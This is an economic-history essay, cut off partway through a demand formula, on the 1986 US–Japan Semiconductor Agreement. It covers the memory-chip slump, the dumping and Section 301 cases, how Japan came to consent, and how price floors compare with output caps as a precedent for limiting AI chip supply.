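# The 1986 US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement as a precedent for pressing allies to limit chip output

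## The memory-chip market and the slump of 1985

Under the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement of 1986, Japan, facing American duties and sanctions, accepted minimum prices for its memory chips and the expectation of a larger foreign share of its chip market. The agreement set no production quota, but Japan's trade ministry cut chip output to hold prices up. The deal therefore interests people who want governments to limit the supply of AI chips (the processors, with their attached memory, that train and run large AI models). Those chips and the machines that make them come largely from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so an American government that wanted a limit would again have to press its allies.

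### DRAMs and EPROMs

The dispute centered on two products. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of a computer: it holds data while the machine runs and loses them when the power goes off. Erasable programmable read-only memory (EPROM) keeps its contents without power, and a user can wipe it and write to it again. Neither was a large part of the chip business. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, puts DRAMs at 7 percent of American chip purchases in 1985 and EPROMs at 3 percent. (Irwin, an economist, worked on the staff of the President's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986–87 and writes as a skeptic of the agreement.)

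DRAMs come in generations named for the number of bits one chip can store. The 1K chip, with 1,024 bits, appeared in 1970, followed by the 4K in 1973, the 16K in 1976, the 64K in 1979, the 256K in 1982 and the 1M, with about a million bits, in 1985. Within a generation, one firm's chip does the same job as another's, so buyers choose by price. Once a bit of memory costs the same on a new chip as on the old one, demand for the old chip collapses. This happened to the 4K in 1978, and a firm with no 16K chip ready could lose its sales within months.

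Most of the cost of making DRAMs goes into research, design and plant before the first chip leaves the factory. Each additional chip costs very little in materials and labor. When demand is weak, a firm therefore usually loses less by cutting its price and keeping its lines running than by shutting them down. Its rivals face the same choice, so the price falls steeply while output keeps growing. The industry had gone through a slump in 1974–75, before Japanese firms were serious competitors.

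### Learning by doing

The cost of making each chip also falls as the total number made so far rises, an effect economists call learning by doing. Early in a new chip's life, as much as 90 percent of output may be faulty, but with experience the reject rate can drop below 10 percent.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured the effect with quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. In simplified form, their model is

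unit cost = a × (experience)^(−b)

where a is a constant that differs from firm to firm and b sets the speed of learning. Their estimates of b center on roughly 0.32, and since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8, each doubling of experience cuts cost by about 20 percent. A chip that costs $10 to make at some point costs $8 when the firm's experience has doubled and $6.40 when it has doubled again. A chip made by a rival taught a firm about a third as much as a chip of its own, and it made no clear difference whether the rival was at home or abroad. The firms' actual costs were secret, so Irwin and Klenow had to infer them from prices and market shares, using a standard model of competition among a few large producers. Still, a much later estimate comes out close to theirs: Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, find a learning rate of around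 22 percent in chip manufacturing between 2004 and 2019.

Firms learn from production, so each chip a firm makes lowers the cost of those it makes later. A firm can therefore rationally sell below its current cost early in a chip generation and treat the loss as an investment, without intending to drive anyone out of business. From the outside, such pricing looks much the same as predation, which matters when judging the accusations of 1985.

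### How Japanese firms came to lead

In 1978 American firms had 70 percent of the world DRAM market and Japanese firms had less than 30 percent. By 1986 the American share was 20 percent and the Japanese share was about 75 percent. The Japanese producers in the trade cases (NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba, Fujitsu, Mitsubishi and Oki) were large electronics companies that used many of their own chips. Most of their American rivals were midsized firms that depended on chip sales.

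One explanation of the reversal credits the Japanese state, above all the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which oversaw industrial and trade policy. When Japanese firms entered semiconductors in the 1950s, MITI decided who could license foreign technology. Goldberg and colleagues report that the government forced changes favorable to the Japanese side in 40 percent of the license deals it reviewed. Until 1975, Japan limited chip imports by quota and all but barred foreign investment in the industry. From 1976 to 1979, the government paid for a joint research program on very-large-scale integration, meaning chips with far more components than before. Hart (1987), in *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute*, considers this program crucial. Much of its money bought American production equipment, which the engineers took apart to improve on it. The firms shared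 the results instead of each paying for the same research.

Irwin gives the program far less credit. It cost about $200 million over four years, plus some interest-free loans, and in a companion chapter, *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996), he says the American industry's sympathizers "wholly exaggerated" MITI's role. He adds that Washington spent ten times as much on chip research as Tokyo did in 1986. But most of the American money went to defense work, and Japanese firms had already built their lead by 1981, which weakens the comparison.

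The protected home market may have mattered more than the subsidies. When learning effects are strong, a firm that can count on its domestic customers produces more, which lowers its costs and helps it win exports. *Market Access and International Competition* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1986) simulates the 16K market from 1978 to 1983 with these effects. Without a closed home market, the simulated Japanese firms could not compete even in Japan, but the protection cost Japan more than it gained. The result depends on a fast learning rate, 28 percent per doubling of cumulative output, taken from older industry figures. Irwin and Klenow's estimates for the 16K generation are about that high, which gives the assumption some support. It is less clear that the market was really closed after 1975, since few formal barriers remained and Japanese electronics firms had their own reasons to buy from each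 other.

The rival explanation is that Japanese firms invested more and manufactured better. Between 1978 and 1985 they invested about 28 percent of their sales in plant and equipment, compared with 16 percent for American firms. Many had close ties to a large bank, which helped them borrow and survive bad years. American firms cut investment after the 1974–75 slump and then could not meet demand when it surged in 1977. Japanese firms supplied the shortfall and had 40 percent of the market for 16K chips by 1979. American firms cut back again in the recession of 1981–82 while Japanese firms kept investing, and by the end of 1981 the Japanese had 70 percent of the market for 64K chips.

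Quality mattered too. Around 1980 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard reported that the Japanese memory chips it bought had far fewer defects than the American ones. The Los Angeles Times (1995) put the Japanese defect rate at one twenty-seventh of the American rate. American producers angrily denied the report but later had to concede it was right. The evidence on production cost is less clear. Pozdena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in 1987, compared production lines in the two countries and found no significant difference in how much silicon they processed with given labor and equipment. But he could measure only the area of silicon processed, not the number of working chips produced, so he would have missed any Japanese advantage in yield. Irwin and Klenow found that Japanese firms learned at the same speed as other firms.

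On balance, the investment explanation fits the timing best, since each Japanese advance came when American firms had held back on investment. State support and a sheltered market probably made Japanese investment less risky in the early years, though they do not explain the defect rates. A strong dollar in the early 1980s also hurt American exporters, independently of Japanese policy.

American trade law gave the chipmakers a case over access to the Japanese market only if a government was behind the barriers, so they had a strong reason to emphasize MITI's role. How much control MITI had over Japanese firms also affected whether the later agreement could work, because the agreement relied on the ministry to restrain them.

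### The slump

American shipments of microcomputers grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, and chipmakers added capacity in the expectation that this growth would continue. They spent $6 billion on plant and equipment in 1984, when the industry's sales were little more than $20 billion. In 1985 microcomputer shipments fell by 8 percent. Computer makers reduced their stocks of chips, and by late 1985 one research firm estimated worldwide demand at about 40 percent of chip factories' capacity.

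Prices gave way. Irwin has the 256K DRAM falling from $31 in the first quarter of 1984 to $3 by the middle of 1985. Hart gives a series from the research firm Dataquest that reaches the same level a few months later:

| Date | Price of one 256K DRAM |
|---|---|
| January 1984 | $38.00 |
| April 1984 | $31.00 |
| October 1984 | $17.50 |
| April 1985 | $9.75 |
| July 1985 | $4.75 |
| October 1985 | $2.75 |
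| January 1986 | $2.10 |

Some of this was the ordinary effect of learning, but nobody had expected such a steep fall so quickly. The DRAM market shrank by about 60 percent in 1985, while chip sales overall fell by about 20 percent. American firms that sold chips on the open market went from a pretax profit of 14 percent of sales to a loss of almost 10 percent, and cut about 55,000 jobs. Intel, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Motorola and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAMs. Mostek, once a leading producer, collapsed, and the French company Thomson bought what was left. Among American firms, only Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Boise, Idaho, kept making DRAMs for sale, though IBM and AT&T still made them for their own use.

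Imports from Japan did not directly cause the slump. Japan's share of American chip consumption rose from 7.5 percent in 1982 to 12.3 percent in 1984, then fell to 9.8 percent in 1986. Irwin cites a federal working group's estimate that three-quarters of the drop in American firms' revenue in 1985 came from weaker demand and a quarter from lost market share. Japanese firms also lost money and laid off workers, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to drive their competitors out of business that year.

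Irwin concedes that the import figures understate the pressure from Japan. DRAMs sell in a single world market, so a Japanese factory that drives down the price in Singapore also drives it down in California, even if it ships no chips there. Japanese firms had also added much of the excess capacity. American executives had some reason to blame Japan for the depth of the slump, but not for starting it.

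### The American trade laws

The chipmakers took their complaint to Washington through the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which five of their executives had founded in 1977. Members such as Intel and AMD made their money selling chips and gained from high prices. IBM, which joined in 1982, was the world's largest chip producer, but it bought even more chips from other companies and wanted low prices. The members agreed on pushing to open the Japanese market but not on duties against Japanese chips, so the SIA left the dumping complaints to individual companies.

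Under American law, dumping means selling abroad below the home price or below a constructed cost, which is the government's estimate of what the product costs to make, plus a profit. The second test is the important one in a slump, when any chipmaker may be selling below full cost. In an antidumping case, the Commerce Department decides whether foreign firms have dumped and by how much, and the International Trade Commission, a separate federal agency, decides whether the dumping has injured an American industry. Commerce almost always finds dumping, but the injury ruling is less predictable. If both agencies rule against the foreign firms, importers pay a duty equal to the gap between the actual price and the "fair" one. The process takes about 280 days.

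Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the United States retaliate against foreign governments' trade practices that it judges unfair by imposing tariffs on whatever goods it chooses. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements, handles these cases. It can reject a petition for political reasons, but once it accepts one, it must investigate the complaint and negotiate with the foreign government at the same time.

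Exporters who expect duties often prefer a voluntary export restraint, a limit on exports that their own country adopts at the importing country's request. Under a restraint, the exporters keep the extra money that buyers pay, whereas a duty sends it to the US Treasury. These restraints are less voluntary than the name suggests, since the exporting country usually agrees in order to avoid something worse.

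### Chronology, 1985–1996

- **14 June 1985:** The SIA files a Section 301 petition over access to the Japanese market.
- **24 June 1985:** Micron files an antidumping petition against Japanese 64K DRAMs.
- **30 September 1985:** Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor file one against Japanese EPROMs.
- **December 1985:** The Commerce Department opens its own case on DRAMs of 256K and above.
- **27 May 1986:** The International Trade Commission finds that Japanese 64K DRAMs injured the American industry.
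- **End of July 1986:** Negotiators reach agreement as the legal deadline arrives.
- **2 September 1986:** The two governments sign the agreement.
- **October 1986:** The European Community complains under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the world trade treaty.
- **March 1987:** MITI asks Japanese chipmakers to cut production by 10 percent.
- **27 March 1987:** President Reagan announces 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods.
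- **17 April 1987:** The tariffs take effect.
- **1988:** A GATT panel rules against Japan's monitoring of export prices to third countries; DRAM prices soar in the United States.
- **1989:** American computer makers form a lobby against the price floors.
- **1991:** A new five-year agreement drops the price floors and states the 20 percent market-share target openly.
- **Fourth quarter of 1992:** The foreign share of the Japanese chip market reaches 20.2 percent.
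- **1996:** The 1991 agreement expires.

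## How Japan's consent was obtained

Irwin writes that the United States "forced Japan" to accept the agreement. *Chip Accord Is Turning Point for U.S., Japan*, published in the Los Angeles Times within days of the 1986 deal, also describes Washington as imposing it. But MITI had itself offered part of the deal six months earlier. How far the United States coerced Japan depends on what Japan could have expected if it had refused, which differs between parts of the agreement.

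### Consent under threat

A government consents under threat when it accepts terms that leave it worse off than before because another government would make refusing even worse. This differs from a free bargain, in which a country that refuses stays where it was, and from compulsion, in which refusing has no effect, as when an occupying army shuts a factory. Japan could have refused in July 1986, but the United States would then have imposed duties on its chips and perhaps sanctions on other goods.

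A little arithmetic shows what such a threat has to achieve. Let S be the value to Japan of carrying on as before, A the value of signing, and D the value of refusing and then suffering the penalty, so that S > A > D. If the penalty arrives with probability p, refusing is worth pD + (1 − p)S. Signing is then the better choice when

p > (S − A) / (S − D)

With invented values of 100 for S, 80 for A and 50 for D, Japan should sign if it thinks the penalty is more than 40 percent likely. The United States could make signing more attractive by softening its terms, threatening a harsher penalty, or making the same penalty more certain. American officials did much to make the penalty more certain in 1985 and 1986.

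American officials had already seen how little they could get without a credible penalty. In 1982 Motorola considered a dumping case over 64K DRAMs, dropped the idea, and asked the Commerce Department to monitor Japanese prices informally. "Our only tools were bluff and persuasion," Clyde Prestowitz, a Commerce official who dealt with Japan, later wrote. The bluff worked briefly. Commerce warned MITI that it was inclined to monitor prices, MITI told the Japanese firms, and exports to the United States fell. A few months later the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into whether those firms had colluded to raise prices.

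The formal talks of 1982–83 went no better. The State Department and the National Security Council would not let American negotiators even hint at retaliation. The Americans obtained tariff cuts, better shipment statistics and a confidential note in which MITI's negotiator promised to "encourage" Japanese companies to buy American chips. By mid-1986 the foreign share of the Japanese market was 8.5 percent, no higher than before the promise.

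### The petition and the dumping cases

The SIA's Section 301 petition of June 1985 rested mainly on a comparison of market shares. American firms made 83 percent of chip sales in the United States, 55 percent in Europe and 47 percent in the rest of the world outside Japan, but only 11 percent in Japan. Intel and AMD had wanted the petition to demand import restraints if talks failed. The SIA dropped that demand after IBM and other large chip buyers objected. The final version asked for Japan to buy more American chips and for a system to compare Japanese prices with costs. It also asked for sanctions if Japan would not settle, as long as they did not leave American buyers short of chips.

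USTR accepted the petition on 11 July 1985. By law, it had a year to make a recommendation to the president, who then had 21 days to act. The final deadline was therefore about 1 August 1986.

Micron filed its dumping petition on 64K DRAMs ten days after the SIA filed its own petition. Micron put the gap between Japanese prices and fair value at 94 percent (Long 1988, *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Dispute*). The SIA stayed neutral, but Intel, AMD, Motorola, National Semiconductor, Mostek and Texas Instruments told the International Trade Commission that they supported Micron. In the EPROM petition that followed in September, Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor alleged that the price of a Japanese EPROM had fallen from $17 in January 1985 to $4 by August, against an estimated production cost of $6.34.

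Neither case covered the 256K DRAM, the newer chip in which Japanese firms were strongest. Prestowitz proposed that the Commerce Department open a case itself, without waiting for a company to complain. The department had the authority to do this but had never used it. He wanted the case to give the American side leverage in the talks, which he said needed "shock treatment". Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige agreed. A cabinet-level trade group debated the plan but did not stop it, and the department opened the case on 6 December 1985. Baldrige extended it to future generations of DRAM so that Japanese firms could not escape it by moving to the 1M chip.

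The commercial minister at the Japanese embassy called the move "very regrettable," and the American ambassador in Tokyo, Mike Mansfield, reportedly criticized how Washington had handled it. A week later, a White House aide announced that Baldrige had exceeded the president's authorization by including future chips. Baldrige defended the decision at a meeting on 16 December, and the White House staff dropped the objection. The episode gave Japan some reason to doubt that the administration would stay united, though in this instance it did.

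By the spring of 1986 all three dumping cases had gone against the Japanese firms at every stage. The dates and figures here come from Irwin, Hart and Long:

| Product | Who started the case | Preliminary injury ruling | Dumping margins | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K DRAM | Micron, June 1985 | August 1985 | 11.9 to 35.3 percent (final, April 1986) | Final injury ruling, May 1986 |
| EPROM | Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor, September 1985 | November 1985 | 21.7 to 188 percent (preliminary, March 1986) | Commerce's final ruling, due 30 July 1986 |
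| DRAM of 256K and above | Commerce Department, December 1985 | January 1986 | 19.8 to 108.7 percent (preliminary, March 1986) | Commerce's final ruling, due 1 August 1986 |

The margins are percentages of the actual price, so a margin of 108.7 percent meant a duty larger than the value of the chips. The exporter was not necessarily losing money on that scale, or at all, because the constructed cost had to include a profit of at least 8 percent. Irwin reports that in the 64K case, the one Japanese firm with verifiable profit figures had earned more than 8 percent in the first half of 1985. Commerce then assumed the same higher profit for the other firms, which raised their "fair" prices too.

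The injury ruling of May 1986 was also open to dispute. The commission voted 4 to 2 that Japanese 64K chips had injured the American industry. Anne Brunsdale, who dissented, pointed out that imports from Japan had fallen from 29.3 percent of American consumption in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985. The chip had been profitable overall in those three years, with an average gross margin of nearly 18 percent, despite deep losses in 1985. These objections were reasonable, but they made little difference to the bargaining because the duties depended on the votes, whether or not the majority had the better argument.

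### Why the duties were a stronger threat than sanctions

Dumping duties follow automatically from the two agencies' rulings, without a cabinet vote, and diplomats cannot negotiate them away. To avoid them, an exporter has to reach a suspension agreement, accepting conditions such as minimum prices in return for Commerce halting the case before the final ruling.

The duties would take effect unless somebody stopped them, but Section 301 sanctions required the president to choose to impose them on an ally. Japan had good reason to think he might not, since every official who cared about the alliance could argue for delay. So p was close to 1 for the duties and much lower for the sanctions, even though sanctions could have hit any Japanese product and might have done more damage.

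The duties had also begun to affect importers before anything was final. From March 1986, importers had to post a bond for the preliminary margins, so a company importing $1 million of chips at the highest DRAM margin had to post security for nearly $1.1 million. Long reports that Commerce brought forward its preliminary finding on the 256K chip to speed up a settlement, and he calls this extraordinary. Japanese chip sales to the United States fell by 41 percent in the first half of 1986, to $517 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' August 1986 report *Pact With Japan*. The newspaper attributed the fall partly to trade tensions and partly to the yen's sharp rise against the dollar.

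The chipmakers also had leverage because American negotiators needed the companies that had filed the petitions to cooperate in closing the cases. A deal that satisfied the diplomats but not the chipmakers would have been hard to carry through. The 256K case was the exception because the government had started it and could offer to suspend it, which made it particularly useful in bargaining.

The outcome was still uncertain, since the commission's final injury rulings on EPROMs and 256K DRAMs were not due until September and two commissioners had already voted against finding injury in the 64K case. Japanese firms could have waited and hoped to win over more commissioners. Irwin thinks the 64K ruling left them little hope, and they seem to have thought so too.

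### Divisions in Washington

*Demanding Results* (Kunkel 2001), a history of American efforts to open Japanese markets, describes a long contest between "hardliners" and "free traders." The hardliners came from Congress and from industries that competed with Japan. The free traders worked mostly in the executive branch and the national security agencies, and professional economists supported them. The chip dispute broadly fits this division, though some agencies took unexpected sides.

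The National Security Council opposed any trade action against Japan. The Defense Department stayed neutral. One faction there worried about depending on foreign chips, but another wanted cheap components and good relations with a strategic ally. The Central Intelligence Agency also worried about dependence. In cabinet-level meetings, the trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, sometimes argued against the president's national security adviser that the chip industry mattered to national security.

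The State Department had usually protected Japan from such campaigns. Senator Alan Cranston of California arranged for SIA executives to meet Secretary of State George Shultz, and their market-share charts apparently persuaded him. Prestowitz regarded State's change of position as the critical one. It took the strongest opponent of acting against Japan out of the debate over sanctions.

Economists at the Office of Management and Budget, the Council of Economic Advisers and the Justice Department asked which current Japanese policy the SIA was objecting to, since Japan had abolished its import quotas in 1975. They also expected any agreement to produce a worldwide cartel, with governments fixing prices and dividing up markets. Their warning did not stop the agreement, but it was a good forecast, since MITI was asking firms to cut output within a year.

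American industry was split as well. Makers of chip-manufacturing equipment publicly opposed the SIA's petition because Japanese chip factories were their customers. An official of their trade association said that American chipmakers were placing no orders and that Japanese orders were keeping the equipment firms alive. The equipment makers do not appear to have lobbied, however. Computer makers and other chip buyers stood to lose much more from higher prices, but the SIA consulted their main association, the American Electronics Association, before filing. The association wrote to USTR in support, because many of its members hoped to sell more in Japan themselves and did not expect the case to raise chip prices.

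Congress was almost unanimous in favoring pressure on Japan. Porges (1991) recalls in *U.S.-Japan Trade Negotiations* that the Senate had voted 92 to 0 in 1985 to condemn Japan as an unfair trader. In March 1986, 53 senators warned the president that trade relations with Japan would shape any trade bill that year. In May the House voted 408 to 5 to recommend retaliation if Japan would not agree to open its chip market. None of this bound the president, but the administration was desperate to avoid a law that would force it to punish countries with trade surpluses, and being visibly tough on Japan was one way to avoid it. Japan therefore had reason to take the threat of retaliation seriously, even though retaliation was at the president's discretion.

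### What each side wanted

MITI and Japan's electronics association wanted to end both the Section 301 case and the dumping cases without specific promises about sales to third countries or foreign sales in Japan. The SIA insisted on those promises. It wanted measurable foreign sales in Japan and an end to low-priced Japanese sales everywhere. Studies it had commissioned estimated that its members would have 24 to 40 percent of the Japanese market under "free" conditions.

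The office of US Trade Representative Clayton Yeutter essentially wanted whatever would satisfy the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). Only officials could take part in the formal talks, but SIA representatives often sat in the next room, ready to tell the American negotiators what the industry could accept. Yeutter later joked to an SIA audience that many of them had become "permanent fixtures" at his office.

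MITI made its first serious offer in January 1986, proposing a floor under the prices of Japanese chips sold in the United States. This would have dealt with the dumping complaints, which covered only U.S. sales, but the American firms turned it down.

American chipmakers had a sound commercial reason to oppose a price floor that covered only the United States. Memory chips are easy to ship, so Japanese firms would have sold their surplus elsewhere at lower prices, and American chipmakers would have lost sales in Europe and Asia. The United States would have become what Irwin calls a "high-price island," where computer makers paid more for memory than their foreign competitors did and had a reason to move production abroad. The American firms also told MITI that a price floor might break antitrust law. This argument is hard to take at face value, because they were asking for a similar arrangement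 worldwide.

MITI also made an offer on market access, reportedly telling SIA members that Japan's five largest chip users would buy 20 percent of their chips from American suppliers by 1990. The SIA calculated that this would raise the American share of the whole market by only four percentage points, to about 13 percent, and rejected the offer as disingenuous. MITI sometimes approached individual SIA members, bypassing both the association and the American government. Irwin suspects that it hoped to divide the industry. If so, the plan was sensible, given how differently IBM and Micron saw their interests, but it did not work.

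By the end of March 1986 the talks had broken down, largely over access to the Japanese market. The two sides had also failed to agree on how to prevent dumping and what rules should apply in third countries.

### The last two months

Yeutter and the MITI minister, Michio Watanabe, revived the talks in a fourteen-hour session on 28 May 1986, the day after the final injury ruling on the 64K chip. They agreed in outline that Japan would have its firms' costs and prices monitored and use its "best efforts" to raise American chip sales in Japan, while the United States would drop or suspend its cases. They left the details to their deputies, who failed to settle them in June.

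Late that month Michael Smith, Yeutter's deputy, told the Japanese that the cabinet was ready to retaliate if the talks failed. Prestowitz doubted that anyone could know how the cabinet would have voted, and wrote that "to some extent Smith's move was a ploy to scare them." Irwin calls it a highly credible bluff. Japanese officials could not know what the cabinet would decide, and they had just watched the House vote and the State Department change sides. The cabinet did back tariffs the following spring, but by then it had a signed agreement to enforce, so that decision does not show what it would have done in 1986.

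By this point the deadlines all fell around the end of July. Commerce's final ruling on EPROMs was due on the 30th and its ruling on 256K DRAMs on 1 August. The president also had to act on the Section 301 case at about that time. The talks ran up to the deadline, and accounts differ on exactly when they ended. Irwin writes that the negotiators finished shortly before midnight on 30 July, while Long puts the deal on the 31st, minutes before the duties would have applied. The Japanese political scientist Satoshi Oyane writes that they missed the legal deadline by several hours (*経済摩擦による国際レジームのガバナンス化*, 2001, a thesis on the chip disputes that draws on interviews with people involved).

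Some of the wording was loose enough for each side to read it differently. For third countries, the text committed Japan only to "monitor, as appropriate" its firms' costs and prices, and the 20 percent market share was left to a secret letter. Texas Instruments had eight lawyers at a meeting to help its executives understand the agreement, and one company official who attended told the Los Angeles Times that he still did not know what it meant. The vagueness made it easier for Japan to sign, but it also made later disagreement over what Japan had promised likely.

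### Did the United States coerce Japan?

The price floor on sales to the United States is the part of the agreement that is hardest to describe as coerced, because MITI offered it and it was better for Japanese firms than duties. Suppose a Japanese firm sells a chip for $2. If the United States adds a $1 duty and the buyer bears all of it, the buyer pays $3, the firm still receives $2, and the US Treasury receives $1. Under a $3 price floor, the buyer pays the same and purchases fall by the same amount, but the firm receives the extra dollar.

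The real difference was probably smaller than in this example, because a Japanese firm could in principle have escaped a dumping duty by raising its own price to the "fair" level. An agreement still spared the firms years of arguing with the Commerce Department about dumping margins. It also gave MITI a reason to get all of them to raise prices together.

The firms badly needed higher prices. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, cites reports that Japanese memory makers lost $4 billion in 1985–86, twice as much as the Americans. *ロバート・ノイスの逆襲* (2013), an article in the SEAJ Journal, the magazine of Japan's chip-equipment industry, retells a 1986 conversation between Robert Noyce of Intel, one of the SIA's founders, and his colleague Andrew Grove. Noyce thought that Japanese firms had sold cheaply to win market share and planned to profit later, but that the advance of Korean producers had spoiled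 the plan. He thought they would have to give up a strategy that was strangling them. This is a competitor's opinion, which reached the magazine through a biography of Grove, but the losses make it plausible.

MITI made its January offer only after the Americans had filed three cases and started a fourth. Because the offer was meant to stop those cases, it was also a response to pressure. But exports had fallen in 1982 after only a mild warning, which suggests that it took little pressure to get this kind of restraint from MITI.

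The word "forced" does seem fair for Japan's promises about third countries and its own market. Japan had resisted both through months of talks, and the dumping cases gave it no legal reason to concede them. Dumping duties protect only the market of the country that imposes them. The United States could not tax a Japanese chip sold in Singapore, and a dumping case has nothing to do with whose chips a Japanese television maker buys. The Section 301 case did cover access to the Japanese market, but its penalty was uncertain. Washington used the duties it was about to impose at home to get concessions that the dumping laws could not have given it.

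The duties are much easier to call a threat in the 256K case, which the Commerce Department opened to have something to bargain with, than in the cases that Micron and Intel brought for their own reasons. An American official could have argued, with some justification in the Micron and Intel cases, that the duties were not a threat because world trade rules allowed them, the Japanese firms had dumped under American law, and an offer to suspend a lawful penalty is a favor.

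The Japanese side was also divided. Oyane summarizes earlier research that found MITI eager for a quick settlement while the industry held out. The firms disagreed among themselves because some depended on American sales much more than others. Ellis Krauss, one of the scholars Oyane discusses, argues that an agreement with Washington would give MITI more power over companies that had been growing more independent. Another, Hideo Sato, thinks that MITI moved ahead of the industry, consulted it too little and accepted terms that the ministry would struggle to carry out. Nobuo Matsunaga, Japan's ambassador in Washington at the time, later said that he had opposed the secret letter.

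Irwin reports that the Japanese electronics association felt "abandoned by MITI." The firms might profit from higher prices under the deal, but they also had to give the Commerce Department their cost figures, and their government had promised that foreign competitors would sell more in Japan. The most efficient firms may have preferred to keep cutting prices until weaker rivals gave up.

The Japanese exporters signed the suspension agreements covering their sales to the United States. Only the government made the promises about third countries and about foreign chips in Japan, and MITI had no legal power to make the firms keep them.

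## Price floors and how they differ from an output cap

The agreement restrained Japanese firms through prices rather than a limit on output. A price floor and an output cap can lead to the same result in a stable market, but their results differ when demand grows or costs fall, as both regularly do in the chip industry.

### Four ways to restrict supply

Under a price floor, a firm may not sell chips below a set price but may sell as many as buyers will take at that price. An export limit restricts how many chips may leave the country, or go to one destination, but does not restrict domestic sales. An output cap restricts how many chips firms may make, wherever they sell them. A capacity limit restricts how much manufacturing capacity firms may have, but not how much of it they use.

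Capacity and output can drift a long way apart in chipmaking. Firms etch many chips at once onto a wafer, a thin disk of silicon, and they measure capacity by the number of wafers a factory can start in a given period. Flamm (1993), in *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value*, models output as

chips made = wafer capacity × share of capacity in use × working chips per wafer

If a firm learns to get 200 working chips from a wafer instead of 100, it doubles its output without adding machines. A fixed limit on wafer capacity therefore allows more chips as a chip generation matures and yields improve.

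### What the agreement contained

GATT's *Arrangement Concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986), the full text of the agreement as Washington sent it to the other members of the trade treaty, contains two sets of price rules for sales to the United States.

The suspension agreements covered EPROMs and DRAMs of 256K and above. Every quarter, Commerce gave each company a minimum price for each product, called the foreign market value (FMV). The companies had to report all their US sales and their costs, which Commerce could audit. An agreement of this kind needed nearly all exporters to join and could lapse if coverage fell below 85 percent.

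The 1991 agreement dropped the FMVs, but Japanese firms had to keep collecting the same cost data so that Commerce could bring a new dumping case quickly. Flamm suspects that this kept an unofficial price floor in place. The suspended EPROM case stayed open until Commerce ended it in May 1997 (U.S. Department of Commerce, 1997).

The second set of rules covered chips that might cause future disputes. An annex lists static memory chips, 8-bit and 16-bit microprocessors, 8-bit microcontrollers and several kinds of logic chip. Japanese exporters of these products had to report their costs and export prices to MITI. If the United States had evidence that a firm was selling below its "company-specific fair value," it could call for consultations, which had to end within 14 days unless both governments agreed to extend them. Japan would then take "appropriate actions" allowed by its own laws. Either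 government could add a chip that met the agreed criteria, but both had to agree to remove one. The United States also kept its right to open new dumping cases, so reporting this data did not protect Japanese firms from them.

The agreement ran until 31 July 1991. If emergency talks failed, either government could cancel all or part of it with sixty days' notice.

Although the agreement came out of a glut, the closest its text comes to limiting supply is paragraph I.4, in which both governments state their intention to avoid policies that "stimulate inordinate increases in semiconductor production capacity." This is a promise about subsidies, so a firm could still build as many factories as it liked with its own money. The text does not define "inordinate." The promise appears in the part on market access, separate from the dumping rules, and shares a sentence with one about access to patents.

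### How the Commerce Department set a floor

In outline, the calculation was

FMV = (manufacturing cost + general expenses) × 1.08

The accounting is easiest to follow in the appendix to the agreement, which set the reporting rules for the chips on MITI's list. Those rules did not cover DRAMs and EPROMs, but Flamm describes a very similar Commerce method for those chips, average cost plus 8 percent.

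A firm first added up its costs for processing wafers and assembling and testing the chips, including supervision, energy and equipment depreciation. It divided this total by the number of chips that passed the final test, so a firm with many faulty chips had a high unit cost. It then added general expenses (selling, interest, administration and general research), which had to be at least 10 percent of manufacturing cost. Finally, it added a profit of 8 percent of the combined total.

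American dumping law used the same two figures, 10 percent for overheads and 8 percent for profit, as minimums, so a firm with low overheads or thin margins could not ask for a lower floor on those grounds. Together they put the floor at least 18.8 percent above manufacturing cost (1.10 × 1.08 = 1.188).

Two of the appendix's rules raised the minimum price at awkward times. Firms had to include the cost of idle production lines in the cost of the chips they made, so the minimum price would rise if they cut production, or in a slump, when buyers were least willing to pay. Firms also had to charge each period's chip research against that period's sales. An established company could spread the expense over many products, but Flamm points out that a newcomer, with research to pay for and few sales, would have to start with a very high price.

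Irwin explains that Commerce set a separate floor for each company so that low-cost producers could still cut their prices. A single floor for all of Japan would have protected the least efficient firms from the most efficient. Under separate floors, buyers would go first to the firm with the lowest floor, and a high-cost firm could sell only what its cheaper rivals could not supply.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Observations on the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Arrangement* (1987) that American negotiators had "clearly envisioned" unprofitable firms leaving the market in either country once the price floors were in place. The negotiators expected the floors to shrink the industry, which may explain why they asked for so little on capacity.

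### A worked example

Suppose a firm's experience doubles every quarter and its costs fall by 20 percent each time, about the rate Irwin and Klenow measured. Suppose also that its general expenses are 10 percent of manufacturing cost and that Commerce bases each quarter's floor on the previous quarter's costs. The dollar figures are invented.

| Quarter | Manufacturing cost per chip | Full cost, with general expenses | Floor, from last quarter's full cost |
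|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | $2.75 | – |
| 2 | $2.00 | $2.20 | $2.97 |
| 3 | $1.60 | $1.76 | $2.38 |
| 4 | $1.28 | $1.41 | $1.90 |

From the second quarter on, the floor is always 35 percent above the chip's current cost (1.08 ÷ 0.80 = 1.35), even though the law calls for only 8 percent profit, because the cost figures are a quarter old. If they were two quarters old, the gap would be 69 percent. A delay that long is plausible because firms reporting to MITI had 60 days after the end of a quarter to send in their costs. In practice, Commerce also collected the firms' estimates of future costs, which would have narrowed the gap if it trusted them.

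A demand curve gives the quantity that goes with each price. A simple one is

quantity = a × (price)^(−e)

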